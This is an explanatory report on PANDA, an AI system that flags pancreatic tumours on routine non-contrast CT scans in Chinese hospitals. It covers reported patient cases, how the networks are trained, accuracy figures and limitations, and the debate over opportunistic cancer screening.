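# AI screening for tumours missed by doctors in Chinese hospitals

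## What was reported in January 2026, and the medicine behind it

In January 2026 China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that software reading ordinary hospital scans had found pancreatic tumours that doctors might have missed. The software is PANDA, short for "pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence". DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built it to look for abnormal areas in the pancreas on CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray pictures of the body. Hospitals run it on scans that a doctor has already ordered for another reason, so it can find a tumour in someone who came in about a cough.

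Xinhua's *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026) opens with such a patient, a Mr Fang from Jiaxing, in the eastern province of Zhejiang. Fang went to a local hospital in early 2025 with a persistent cough. His chest CT looked normal and he went home. Days later the hospital phoned to tell him that an AI system had marked a suspicious shadow on his pancreas in the scan. Fang thought the call was a scam and nearly hung up. Further tests confirmed a tumour, and surgeons removed it in a minimally invasive operation in April 2025. His surgeon, Shen Yiyu, credits the software with saving Fang's life.

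The New York Times had published a similar story on 2 January, two weeks before Xinhua's. Wang (2026), in *In China, A.I. Is Finding Deadly Tumors That Doctors Might Miss*, described Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer who went for a routine diabetes check-up at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, also in Zhejiang. Three days later Zhu Kelei, the head of the pancreatic department, whom Qiu had never met, called and asked him to come back. PANDA, which the hospital had been using in a clinical trial since November 2024, had flagged Qiu's CT scan. Zhu removed the tumour, and by the time of a follow-up visit in November 2025 Qiu felt perfectly healthy and was growing vegetables.

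### The kind of tumour both men had

Both reports correctly describe pancreatic cancer as one of the deadliest cancers, but neither man had the type that makes it so deadly.

Most pancreatic cancers are ductal adenocarcinomas, which start in the ducts that carry digestive juice out of the pancreas. Fang and Qiu had neuroendocrine tumours, which start in the hormone-making cells. These are rare, with a rate of about 0.3 per 100,000 people, less than a tenth of the rate for pancreatic cancer, according to 谢 and 陈 in the Chinese newspaper Health News. Neuroendocrine tumours tend to grow slowly at first but become dangerous once they spread to other organs. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, had one and died eight years after it appeared. 谢 and 陈 put five-year survival after surgery at over 90%. About four in five of these tumours cause no hormonal symptoms, and doctors usually come across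 those during a check-up or on a scan of the area, so an accidental find like Fang's is fairly normal.

The two men are therefore weak examples of what the software is for. Fang told Xinhua that without the alert he would have missed his chance. He may be right, but nobody can tell from his case, because a slow-growing tumour might have stayed operable for years or never harmed him. Most of the cancers that PANDA has helped to find in Ningbo are ductal adenocarcinomas, which are deadlier. Zhu told the Times that they made up 20 of about two dozen.

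Xinhua named Qiu's tumour type and mentioned Jobs, and the Times explained the type in a parenthesis. Oman Observer's *AI is finding deadly tumours that doctors might miss* (2026), a shortened reprint of the Times report, leaves out the sentence on Qiu's tumour, so its readers would naturally assume he had the usual disease.

### Which account of the Ningbo patients to believe

Xinhua also mentions a 57-year-old retiree at the Ningbo hospital, who is almost certainly Qiu. Xinhua says he was scanned because of "stomach discomfort", whereas the Times reports that he had no symptoms and was at a diabetes check-up.

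The diabetes version has better support. Wang met both Qiu and his surgeon. 郜 and 张 (2026) tell the same story in *改写着『生死簿』*, a feature in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News. They add that the patient visited the endocrinology department in autumn, and that the written scan report did not mention his lesion, which was under two centimetres across. Their feature came out three months after the Times report and refers to it, so it is not fully independent. Zhao (2026) repeats the diabetes check-up, probably from the Times, in *Medical AI collaboration form of lifesaving quality control*, a China Daily column. In *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*, a Hangzhou newspaper report, 夏 (2026) agrees that the patient in the Times was diabetic but dates his scan to late 2023. That date must be wrong, since the hospital started using PANDA about a year later.

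None of these accounts explains why a diabetes check-up included a CT scan. The scan would make sense if Qiu had mentioned a stomach complaint during the visit. Zhu also told the Times that all the patients whose cancers the tool had found had come in with complaints like bloating or nausea. So the two versions may conflict less than they seem to. There is good evidence that Qiu went in for his diabetes, but it is less certain that he had no symptoms at all.

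Other reports from Ningbo describe a 65-year-old man who appears to be a different patient. According to Qian (2025), in *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer*, he came in after three days of dizziness. Doctors saw nothing unusual on an ultrasound and a CT scan, but the software marked a 1.5-centimetre lesion on the CT, and the hospital operated after a more detailed scan. 互联网早读课's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到“看脸”了* (2026), a post that a user uploaded to the Chinese portal Ifeng, calls him Mr Qiu, the same name as the bricklayer, but writes the surname as 丘, where the Xinmin feature has 邱 for the bricklayer. The post dates his visit to 17 January 2025 and gives his diagnosis as ductal adenocarcinoma. If that is correct, he is a much better example of what PANDA's makers hope for than either of the men in the January headlines, though a user's post is weak evidence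 for a diagnosis.

### What else was in the Xinhua report

Despite its headline, much of the Xinhua report is about software that does not look for tumours. It describes a township health centre in Hebei province where a prescription-checking system from the Chinese company iFLYTEK warned a doctor that a prescription was unsuitable for the patient and suggested an alternative. It also describes how a drug company, SSY Group, uses AI to search a library of 300 million compounds for promising new drugs, doing in just over a month work that used to take two to three years.

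The distinction matters mostly because Xinhua's largest figures, 250,000 primary care doctors, 77,000 local institutions and 1.1 billion suggestions, all belong to iFLYTEK's system. They don't show how widely hospitals use PANDA, which Xinhua places in large city hospitals and in some county hospitals across four provinces. Xinhua also notes that in April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration named PANDA a "breakthrough device". That status speeds up the agency's review of a product but is not an approval.

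### Why doctors find pancreatic cancer late

The pancreas makes digestive juice and the hormones that control blood sugar. It is about 15 centimetres long and lies deep in the abdomen, behind the stomach and in front of the spine, beside the bile duct and some of the body's largest blood vessels. 郜 and 张 explain that a doctor cannot feel it during a physical examination, and that ultrasound often does not show it clearly.

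A pancreatic tumour under two centimetres usually causes no discomfort. Later, an ache in the upper abdomen is easily mistaken for a stomach problem, back pain for a strained muscle, and a sudden rise in blood sugar for ordinary diabetes. A tumour in the head of the pancreas tends to cause jaundice, while one in the tail tends to cause pain, tiredness and weight loss. Zhu described this pattern in *AI-Powered Early Screening Brings New Progress in Fighting King of Cancers* (Cui, 2025), a report for the Chinese magazine Caixin, and said that in more than 20 years of work he had seen very few early cancers smaller than two centimetres. In about 60% of patients, the cancer has already spread to other organs by the first diagnosis. Including patients whose tumours have grown into the surrounding tissue, more than 80% can no longer be cured by surgery.

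*Pancreatic cancer burden in China from 1990 to 2023*, an analysis of data from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that China had 118,381 new cases and 114,949 deaths in 2023. The uncertainty range for new cases is wide, from about 104,000 to 135,000, but Cui's figures for 2022, from China's National Cancer Center, are close, at 118,700 cases and 106,300 deaths. There are nearly as many deaths as new cases, whereas most cancers have far fewer deaths than new cases. The analysis also estimates that fewer people were living with the disease in 2023 than developed it that year. New cases have risen by 169% since 1990, but the age-adjusted rate has stayed roughly stable, so most of the increase comes from a larger and older population.

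Estimates of five-year survival in China run from about 7% to 9%, and the Times gives around 10%. Jin Gang, a pancreatic surgeon at Changhai Hospital in Shanghai who works on the AI project, told 郜 and 张 that 85% of patients live five years after surgery if the tumour is under one centimetre and has not reached the lymph nodes. The case for looking for tumours early rests on this difference, but the difference does not by itself prove that finding them early makes people live longer.

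### The two kinds of CT

When doctors suspect pancreatic cancer, they usually order a contrast-enhanced CT, in which a dye injected into a vein brightens tissue according to how much blood flows through it. A ductal adenocarcinoma has a poor blood supply, so it typically shows up as a dark patch in a brighter pancreas. On a non-contrast CT, taken without dye, the tumour is nearly the same shade of grey as the healthy tissue around it. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the Nature Medicine paper that introduced PANDA, reports that the field had long considered it impossible to identify ductal adenocarcinoma this way.

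The dye gives a better picture, but it makes some patients feel sick or flushed and can cause allergic reactions. The radiation dose is also higher, largely because the machine scans the same area several times. In one comparison by Cao and colleagues, specialists looked at images from before the injection, from when the dye was in the arteries, and from when it had reached the veins. A scan with dye is also more expensive, at 600 to 900 yuan compared with 200 to 300 yuan without, according to Cui. At the Ningbo hospital, a non-contrast CT costs about $25 before insurance. The extra radiation and expense are plainly worth it for a patient with jaundice, but they are much harder to justify for a healthy person who has perhaps a one in 8,000 chance of developing pancreatic cancer in a given year. This is why doctors use contrast-enhanced CT to diagnose the disease and not to screen for it.

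Chinese outpatient clinics, emergency rooms, wards and check-up centres, however, already produce over 100 million non-contrast scans a year, according to 申's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*. Many people in China have one as part of an annual check-up. Smaller hospitals rely on them because they are cheap and need no injection. The most common type is the chest scan, which doctors order for coughs, pneumonia and lung cancer screening. It accounts for nearly 40% of all CT examinations, according to Cao and colleagues. A chest scan often extends far enough down to include some or all of the pancreas, which is how a scan for Fang's cough showed his tumour.

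### Opportunistic screening and how to measure a test

Opportunistic screening means checking a scan for signs of a disease that nobody was looking for when they ordered it. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 non-contrast scans in a week and the software marks five of them as suspicious, each mark being an alert. Doctors review the five alerts and might ask two patients to return for more tests, a request known as a callback. The other 998 people never notice the screening. An ordinary screening programme of the same size would have to bring in 1,000 people and give each of them a new scan.

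Kai Cao, a radiologist and first author of the Nature Medicine paper, had a personal reason to find the idea attractive. In 2018, while he was training in surgery, the senior surgeon teaching him was diagnosed with advanced pancreatic cancer and died of it. Cao later went through the old records and found a non-contrast CT from ten months before the diagnosis. In hindsight he could see slight abnormalities in the pancreas, but doctors had ordered the scan to check for lung nodules and were looking at the lungs.

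Several easily confused measures describe how well such a test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. If 100 people have it and the test flags 93, the sensitivity is 93%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag. If 1,000 people are free of it and the test flags one of them, the specificity is 99.9%. Cao and colleagues reported that PANDA had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% among 20,530 consecutive hospital and check-up patients. Those results are for pancreatic lesions of every kind, including benign cysts and chronic inflammation, although newspaper reports such as 夏's present them as results for cancer.

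A patient who gets a callback wants to know how likely the alert is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are very high. Jin worked through an example for 郜 and 张 in which 12 of 100,000 people have pancreatic cancer, about the number of new cases in a year among that many people. A test that catches every cancer and has a specificity of 99% would flag those 12, but also 1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 healthy people. The positive predictive value would be 12 out of 1,012, or just over 1%. Jin said "we could not bear" that many false alarms in mass screening, so his team put even more effort into specificity than into sensitivity. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 100 and raises the positive predictive value to around 11%.

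The result also depends on how common cancer is among the people scanned. If 120 of the 100,000 had cancer instead of 12, the 99.9% test would still raise about 100 false alarms, but more than half of the people it flagged would have cancer.

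## How the software finds tumours on scans without contrast dye

PANDA is a chain of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Engineers normally teach such a program to find tumours by showing it thousands of scans on which doctors have outlined the tumours. Doctors could not outline pancreatic tumours on non-contrast CT because they could not see them well enough.

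Many doctors thought the project was hopeless, because hospitals wouldn't bother with dye if tumours showed up without it. *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈然, 2026), a feature for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, describes how Zhang Ling, who leads the cancer screening work at DAMO Academy, came to think otherwise. Zhang first trained a model on contrast-enhanced scans, then tried it on the non-contrast scans that many of the same patients also had on file. Its ability to find tumours dropped only slightly, so the non-contrast images had to contain some trace of them. Even so, Zhang recalls that only three people stuck with the project early on, and the team needed another two or three years to get from an early model to PANDA.

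### Borrowing the outline from a clearer scan

The team solved the training problem by using both of a patient's scans. An experienced radiologist outlined the lesion by hand on the contrast-enhanced CT, where it was easier to see. A computer then transferred the outline to the patient's non-contrast CT through image registration, which means shifting and stretching one image until its organs line up with those in the other. Without this step, the outline could land partly on the wrong tissue, because people breathe and move between scans.

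The registration program is called VoxelMorph, according to Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes clinical trial records. It is itself a neural network that predicts how far each point in one image has to move to match the other. The method works fairly well for the pancreas because it is solid and mostly stays in place, whereas the oesophagus, for which DAMO Academy later used the same method, changes shape with every swallow, as 申 explains.

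The outline shows where the lesion is but not what it is. Cao and colleagues took the diagnosis from surgical pathology, in which pathologists examined the lesions after surgeons had removed them. For the healthy patients, the team checked that they still had no pancreatic disease two years later. The network therefore learned from non-contrast scans labelled with each lesion's location and diagnosis, which a doctor could not reliably get from those scans alone.

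One centre, the Shanghai Institution of Pancreatic Diseases, treated all 3,208 patients in the training set between 2015 and 2020. Of them, 1,431 had ductal adenocarcinoma, 839 had other lesions and 938 had a normal pancreas. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* describes the outlined scans as coming from over 2,000 known pancreatic cancer patients, which is slightly wrong, because several hundred of the 2,270 patients with lesions had benign growths or inflammation.

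A network trained this way can easily learn the wrong thing. If the cancer patients had all drunk water before their scans and the healthy patients hadn't, the network could score very well just by detecting water in the stomach, and it would be useless in another hospital. Cao and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping scan conditions similar for the two groups, including image slice thickness, radiation dose and whether patients drank water.

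### Why it can detect what doctors can't see

Cao and colleagues offer two explanations. First, radiologists don't normally learn to find pancreatic lesions on non-contrast CT, because they use contrast-enhanced CT for that, and they haven't studied thousands of faint, labelled examples. Second, software is more sensitive to small differences in brightness. A CT scanner records a number for each point in the body, which a radiologist sees as a shade of grey on a screen, while the network works with the numbers directly. Zhang told 夏 that training on precisely labelled scans lets the models pick up the weak differences between blood vessels, organs and tumours.

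Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them against each other. Radiologists did improve when they could see PANDA's results, but that doesn't show what they could learn to spot on their own after similar training.

### Three networks in a row

PANDA analyses a scan in three steps, each with its own network.

**Finding the pancreas.** The pancreas takes up very few of the millions of points in an abdominal CT. PANDA therefore starts with a network that marks out the pancreas, so that the later networks only have to process that area. This first network is an nnU-Net, a widely used design for labelling medical images point by point. A U-Net shrinks the image in several steps, which helps it recognise large shapes, and then enlarges it again while adding back the fine detail. The "nn" version chooses many of its own settings to suit the images. Locating an organ doesn't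 require much detail, so PANDA runs this step on a low-resolution copy of the scan, which is faster.

A second network examines the pancreas at full resolution. It outlines any lesion (segmentation) and estimates the probability that the patient has one (classification).

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For this network the formula is:

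*L* = *L*<sub>seg</sub> + 0.3 × *L*<sub>cls</sub>

The first term, the segmentation loss, measures errors in the outline. Half of it comes from checking whether the network has correctly labelled each point as lesion, pancreas or background. The other half is the Dice loss, which depends on how much the network's outline overlaps with the radiologist's. If the radiologist's outline contains 500 points, the network's contains 300 and they share 240, the overlap score is 2 × 240 / (500 + 300) = 0.6, and the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The Dice loss is important when lesions are small, because a network that labelled every point as healthy would get nearly all the points right but have zero overlap with the lesion.

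The second term, the classification loss, measures whether the network gave the right answer for the patient as a whole. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If a patient has a tumour and the network gives that a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, but at 10% it is about 2.3. Cao and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.3 to balance the two terms. A bad mistake about a patient still raises the total substantially. With a segmentation loss of 0.5, the total would be about 0.5 at 90% and about 1.2 at 10%.

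The segmentation term trains the network to recognise and locate lesion tissue, and the classification term trains it to classify the patient as having a lesion or not. Cao and colleagues compared this combined network with a simpler design that only outlines lesions and raises an alert when the outlined area is big enough. The combined network did significantly better. To classify the patient, it collects image features at five levels of detail and keeps only the strongest response for each feature, wherever in the image it occurs. A small lesion can therefore trigger an alert even if the rest of the pancreas looks normal.

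**Sorting the lesion by type.** If the second network finds something abnormal, a third one works out what it probably is. It chooses between these eight categories:

| Type | What it is | Patients in the training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ductal adenocarcinoma | The most common and deadliest pancreatic cancer | 1,431 |
| Intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasm | A mucus-making growth in the ducts that can turn into cancer | 254 |
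| Neuroendocrine tumour | A rarer, usually slower-growing tumour | 140 |
| Serous cystic neoplasm | A fluid-filled growth, almost always benign | 134 |
| Chronic pancreatitis | Long-lasting inflammation | 110 |
| Solid pseudopapillary tumour | A rare tumour that seldom spreads | 98 |
| Mucinous cystic neoplasm | A mucus-filled cyst that can turn into cancer | 37 |
| Other | Anything else | 66 |

This network combines an nnU-Net with a memory transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, calculate which pieces of information are relevant to which others. The "memory" is 200 lists of 320 numbers each. Training turns these lists into something like templates, which store the typical texture of each kind of lesion and where in the pancreas it tends to be. For a new patient, the transformer repeatedly compares the templates with the features that the nnU-Net has extracted from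 the scan, and uses the matches to estimate a probability for each type of lesion. Radiologists similarly use a lesion's position and the shape of the organ around it to tell lesions apart. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, this design sorted lesions better than the simpler one from the previous step.

The doctor gets the outline as well as the probabilities and can go straight to the suspicious spot, but may still see nothing wrong. Cao told 郜 and 张 that these cases are the most stressful for radiologists, because they then have to decide whether to phone the patient. His team is working on another model that turns a non-contrast scan into an imitation of a contrast-enhanced one, as a visual "crutch" for the doctor. It might well help doctors see what led the software to flag a patient. But the imitation contains no new information about the patient, so it can't confirm a tumour the way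 a real scan with dye can.

### Setting the threshold, and learning from mistakes

The lesion-detecting network gives each patient a probability, and somebody has to set the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more lesions but also flags more healthy people.

To limit false alarms, Cao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a specificity of 99% in cross-validation on the training set. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, train the network on all but one group, test it on the remaining group, and repeat until they have tested every group. With 938 healthy patients, a specificity of 99% means about nine false alarms. Doctors who used PANDA on people at high risk could reasonably choose a lower threshold, which would catch more early cancers but cause more false alarms.

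The threshold also worked well at other hospitals. When Cao and colleagues tested PANDA on 5,337 patients from nine other hospitals without adjusting anything, its specificity was 98.8% and its sensitivity for lesions was 93.3%. It also flagged 92.2% of the 283 ductal adenocarcinomas under two centimetres, a size that doctors hardly ever find. However, just over half of the patients had ductal adenocarcinoma, and the healthy ones had clean records for at least two years, so the test included few of the ambiguous cases that a hospital sees every day.

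But 99% is too low for mass screening, as Jin's example showed, so the team collected PANDA's mistakes and trained it further on them. Cao compared this to the "book of errors" in which Chinese pupils copy out questions they got wrong and practise them again. Collecting the difficult cases is called hard example mining, and continuing to train an existing model instead of starting again is called incremental learning.

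The mistakes came from the Shanghai centre, the other hospitals and a first round of 16,420 ordinary patients in Shanghai. The team also added cases of acute pancreatitis, which it had left out of the original training set. Emergency departments often see this sudden inflammation of the pancreas. The team compared the new version, PANDA Plus, with the original on another 4,110 patients scanned at the Shanghai centre in early February 2022. PANDA Plus found lesions just as well, raised over 80% fewer false alarms and detected 90% of the 40 cases of acute pancreatitis.

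The well-known specificity figure of 99.9% is for PANDA Plus, which was tested on the 4,110 patients in the second round. The paper's abstract gives it for all 20,530 patients in the two rounds, but that can't be right, because the original PANDA had a specificity of 99.0% among the 16,420 patients in the first round. The adjusted figure also leaves out false alarms where the patient turned out to have some other abnormality in or near the pancreas. This is defensible, since a doctor might want to know about those too, but it raises the number. The 4,110 patients also came from the same centre as many of the mistakes used to train PANDA Plus, so a new hospital with different scanners and patients might well see a smaller improvement.

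### PANDA Pro

Much less is known about the next version, PANDA Pro. According to the trial record on Syfrah, it is better at telling pancreatitis and cysts apart and makes fewer errors caused by nearby organs, such as the bile duct and the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine). The record gives no figures for either claim.

According to Research & Development World, PANDA often mistakes pancreatitis for a tumour because both change the texture of the pancreas in similar ways on a non-contrast scan.

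TrialX's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model "PANDAPro"* describes the trial, which the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University is running. Researchers first compare PANDA and PANDA Pro on scans from 2018 to 2022 of patients with known diagnoses. They then run PANDA Pro on new non-contrast scans from November 2025 to August 2027, and call patients back for more tests if it reports ductal adenocarcinoma and the radiologist's report mentions no lesion. If those tests also find no cancer, doctors follow the patients for up to two years to make sure. The target is 100,000 participants.

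That follow-up is a strength, because a tumour too small to appear on the second scan would probably become apparent within two years. But the trial has no comparison group. An earlier version of the plan, which Epistemonikos (2024) lists as PANDA Plus, would have randomly assigned radiologists to work with or without the software. It's a pity that the newer plan drops this, since a random comparison would have shown more clearly what the software adds. Syfrah and TrialX list the trial as recruiting, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as completed, and none gives results.

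### How it can find a tumour that isn't in the picture

Chest scans often stop partway down the pancreas. Cao and colleagues had no chest scans in their training set, so during training they randomly cut off part of the pancreas in some of the abdominal scans, so that the networks would also work when a scan showed only part of the organ.

A network can find tumours on scans without contrast dye partly because a tumour also affects the tissue around it. The main pancreatic duct runs the length of the pancreas. If a tumour blocks it, digestive juice builds up behind the blockage and the duct widens, sometimes along several centimetres of its length. The tissue there may also shrink. So a chest scan that shows only part of the pancreas can still show signs of a tumour in the rest of it.

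RSNA's *AI Helps Detect Pancreatic Cancer* (2022) shows how much a network can depend on this sign. A network that predates PANDA failed to outline a patient's tumour but still classified the rest of the pancreas as cancerous, apparently because of a widened duct. When the researchers digitally replaced the duct with normal-looking tissue, the network's result changed to no cancer. Doctors can use the same sign. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* shows the contrast-enhanced scan of an 83-year-old man whose duct was narrowed at one point and widened behind it. No mass was visible, but pathologists confirmed a cancer at its earliest stage.

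The best example of PANDA doing this is a 75-year-old woman in Shanghai, whose case 陈然 describes. She had a CT scan to check her lungs, which covered only part of her pancreas and did not show the tumour. But the duct was wider than normal, and PANDA estimated a 75% probability of a pancreatic lesion. Doctors called her back for a contrast-enhanced CT, which showed a 1.8-centimetre mass in the head of the pancreas. After surgery, pathologists found that only one millimetre of the mass was cancer, making it stage T1a, one of the earliest stages of invasive cancer.

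Probably fewer than three in four patients with a score of 75% have a lesion. About 71% of the patients in the original training set had one, compared with around 1% of the ordinary Shanghai patients in the first round, so a network trained on that set would tend to overestimate the risk in routine use. The score is still useful for deciding whom to check first. It is unclear what the rest of the woman's mass was. It may have been a precancerous growth, in which case surgeons removed it just as it was turning into cancer.

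ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI projects from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions a tumour of less than a millimetre among 16 missed ductal adenocarcinomas that PANDA found in pilot studies. The patient could be the same woman. Cancers this small are rarely found; only four of the 16 were at an early stage.

Cao and colleagues also tested PANDA more systematically on chest scans of 492 patients from the Shanghai centre, of whom 63 had ductal adenocarcinoma, 51 had other lesions and 378 had a normal pancreas. PANDA's sensitivity was 86.0% (about 98 of the 114 lesions) and its specificity was 98.9% (about four false alarms). For ductal adenocarcinoma alone, its sensitivity was 92.1%, even though the scan did not fully cover the lesion in 67% of these patients. Where the scan did not cover the tumour at all, PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients.

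An important limitation of the test is that the chest scans typically dated from only four days before the contrast-enhanced CT that led to the diagnosis. Most were precautionary scans during the Covid-19 pandemic, and doctors were about to find most of these cancers anyway. By then, many of the tumours had probably grown enough to block the pancreatic duct. A smaller tumour, or one in the tail of the pancreas with little duct behind it, would leave less evidence. PANDA might therefore do considerably worse on chest scans taken a year before diagnosis, and these earlier scans matter most for screening.

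### Where it does badly

PANDA is relatively inaccurate with neuroendocrine tumours. Cao and colleagues say that these tumours are rare and vary a lot in appearance, and that some hardly stand out without dye. The original training set contained 140 of them and ten times as many ductal adenocarcinomas. Fang and Qiu both had neuroendocrine tumours, so PANDA can find them, but these two famous cases are not a good guide to how often it does.

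PANDA also has trouble telling types of lesion apart. In the test at other hospitals, it named the right type for 81.4% of 3,669 patients with lesions. But about 75% of them had ductal adenocarcinoma, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right for about 75%. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each type. PANDA scored 52.6%, against 12.5% for the program that always gives the same answer. It can identify some of the rarer lesions, but it often gets them wrong.

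More training examples would probably help the software identify tumour types. When Cao and colleagues retrained PANDA on 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its training data, it improved on every task as the data increased, and most on the harder ones. Mistakes about type matter more if a hospital uses the predicted type to decide whom to call back, as the PANDA Pro trial does, than if every alert leads to a contrast-enhanced CT, which lets doctors make the diagnosis themselves.

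Cao told 郜 and 张 that check-up centres mostly use low-dose CT, which exposes healthy people to less radiation but produces grainier images, making lesions harder for the model to recognise. Changhai Hospital is studying how PANDA performs on low-dose scans of people aged 50 and over. FindATrial's *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer* lists a planned enrolment of 400,000 people at five sites.

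Finally, PANDA has been trained on very few patients from outside East Asia. The original training set came entirely from Shanghai, and of the nine other hospitals in the 2023 test, eight were in mainland China or Taiwan and one was in Prague. Cao and colleagues argue that non-contrast scans should transfer between hospitals more easily than contrast-enhanced ones. This makes sense, because how a contrast-enhanced scan looks depends on how much dye the patient gets and how long the staff wait before scanning. But the argument doesn't cover differences between patients, such as how much fat surrounds the pancreas. Cao and colleagues also call for tests in more countries.

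## What supporters, critics and those in between argue

PANDA can find tumours that are very hard to see on scans taken without dye. Whether hospitals should run it on every scan depends on how many people it helps and how it affects the far larger number who don't have cancer. Supporters think the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. Critics think nobody has shown this yet, and some specialists would use such software only in certain hospitals or for certain patients.

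### The case for checking every scan

Supporters argue that finding more pancreatic tumours before they spread should save lives, because surgery can cure the cancer only at that stage. Doctors usually find it too late to cure. In China, they diagnose it early in fewer than 5% of cases, according to Cui.

The scans that could show these tumours already exist. Zhu told Xinhua that PANDA gives doctors a better chance of catching the disease early, at no extra cost or discomfort to patients. Years before PANDA, two American specialists, Hruban and Lillemoe, noted in Healio's *USPSTF upholds recommendation against screening for pancreatic cancer* (2019) that scans taken for other reasons already "screen" millions of people, and that radiologists may miss lesions on them.

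Supporters also stress that the software doesn't diagnose anyone. Zhang describes its job as finding "the needle in the haystack" and passing it to a doctor. In Ningbo, Zhu's team looks at every scan that PANDA marks as high-risk and phones only the patients who seem to need more tests. A doctor should therefore be able to dismiss many false alarms in a few minutes, without calling the patient. Zhu readily admitted to Wang that PANDA can't compare to a pancreatic specialist, sometimes highlights pancreatitis, and can't distinguish tumours that started in the pancreas from those that spread there from another organ. These weaknesses matter less if a doctor reviews every alert.

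Supporters also argue that specialists are scarce. None of the Ningbo patients whose cancers the tool helped to find had initially seen a pancreatic specialist. Zhao argues that cheap scans and software could help any country with an ageing population and too few specialists. Zhao accepts that people might rely on the software too much but still supports using it, arguing that medicine has always been about "moving the baseline", not perfection.

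If all of this is right, PANDA is worth using even if it finds only a few cancers, because running it costs so little. But a patient who is called back usually needs a contrast-enhanced CT, which adds radiation and expense, and perhaps more tests after that. The supporters' argument therefore depends on callbacks being fairly rare and often justified.

### The case against

Critics base their argument on how rare pancreatic cancer is. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, wrote to Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo might have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and gone through needless callbacks and expensive, invasive tests, only to learn that they were healthy. He had no data from the hospital. His reasoning is the same as in Jin's example, where even a very accurate test flags many more healthy people than people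 with cancer.

This has already happened with the best-known blood test for pancreatic cancer, which measures a substance called CA19-9. Shen, Jamali and Katona (2025), in *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer*, report that in people without symptoms the test has a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 82% to 90%. Yet fewer than one in 100 of those who test positive has the cancer.

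A scan can also find something real that isn't cancer. Shen and colleagues describe a study of 1,400 people at high risk, in which the first round of scans showed pancreatic cysts in 35% and cancer in one. Doctors then have to decide whether to ignore a cyst, keep watching it or operate.

Several outside experts also told Wang they doubted that non-contrast CT could offer as much useful information as other kinds of imaging. They are surely right, so the disagreement is about whether it offers enough to make the alerts useful.

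Finally, critics point out that nobody has proved that patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, counts the PANDA research among the more mature work in its field, but it found no study showing that such software leads to earlier-stage diagnoses, shorter delays, more operations or longer survival. It's reasonable to ask for such proof before a hospital checks everyone, because most people whose scans PANDA reads never asked to be checked for cancer.

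### The American advice against screening

The critics' case closely resembles the advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts that weighs the benefits and harms of preventive care for people without symptoms. Its grades determine which services most American insurers must cover without charge. In 2004 the panel gave pancreatic cancer screening a D, meaning it advises against screening, and it confirmed the grade in August 2019.

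USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2019) reports that the panel found no studies of how accurately CT, MRI or endoscopic ultrasound (an ultrasound probe passed down the throat) detects pancreatic cancer when used for screening, and no evidence that screening helps people live longer. Because the disease is rare and often fatal even when caught early, the panel judged that the benefit of screening could be "no greater than small".

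It judged the harms to be at least moderate, mainly because of false alarms and the treatment that can follow. Operations on the pancreas are dangerous. In a German study of 428 patients, about a third had complications, and in an American study of 21,482 operations, 3.7% of patients died within 30 days.

Some people who go through this don't have cancer. The panel looked at 13 studies of screening, mostly in people with a strong family history of the disease. Surgeons operated on 57 of the people screened and found cancer in 14. Another 38 had growths that might have turned into cancer. The smallest growths of this kind are common, and most never become cancer. In two studies, pathologists found them in 26% and 54% of pancreases removed for reasons other than pancreatic cancer. The panel therefore warned that screening the general population might lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding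 a real tumour that would never have harmed the patient.

PANDA addresses fewer of the objections to screening than its supporters suggest. Zhao writes that doctors discourage mass screening because of radiation and cost, and Wang also mentions radiation. Reusing an existing scan would remove most of those objections. But the Task Force doesn't consider cost, and reusing a scan wouldn't reduce the harms it emphasises, which come from further tests or surgery after an alert.

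Some of the panel's reasoning is now out of date, however. In 2023, Cao and colleagues published the kind of accuracy figures that the panel couldn't find in 2019, though they come from past records. The panel's evidence also suggests that screening causes less worry than Goenka describes. In two studies with 271 participants, most people reported normal levels of distress throughout screening. But they knew they were at high risk and had agreed to the tests, unlike a patient who gets an unexpected phone call after a scan for a cough.

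The advice still stands, although the panel has had little chance to change it. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the panel's chair and vice chair in May 2026 and appointed eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the meeting on 19 and 20 November as the first since March 2025 to take up recommendations. The first day's agenda included three draft recommendations, on cervical cancer, unhealthy alcohol use and depression around childbirth.

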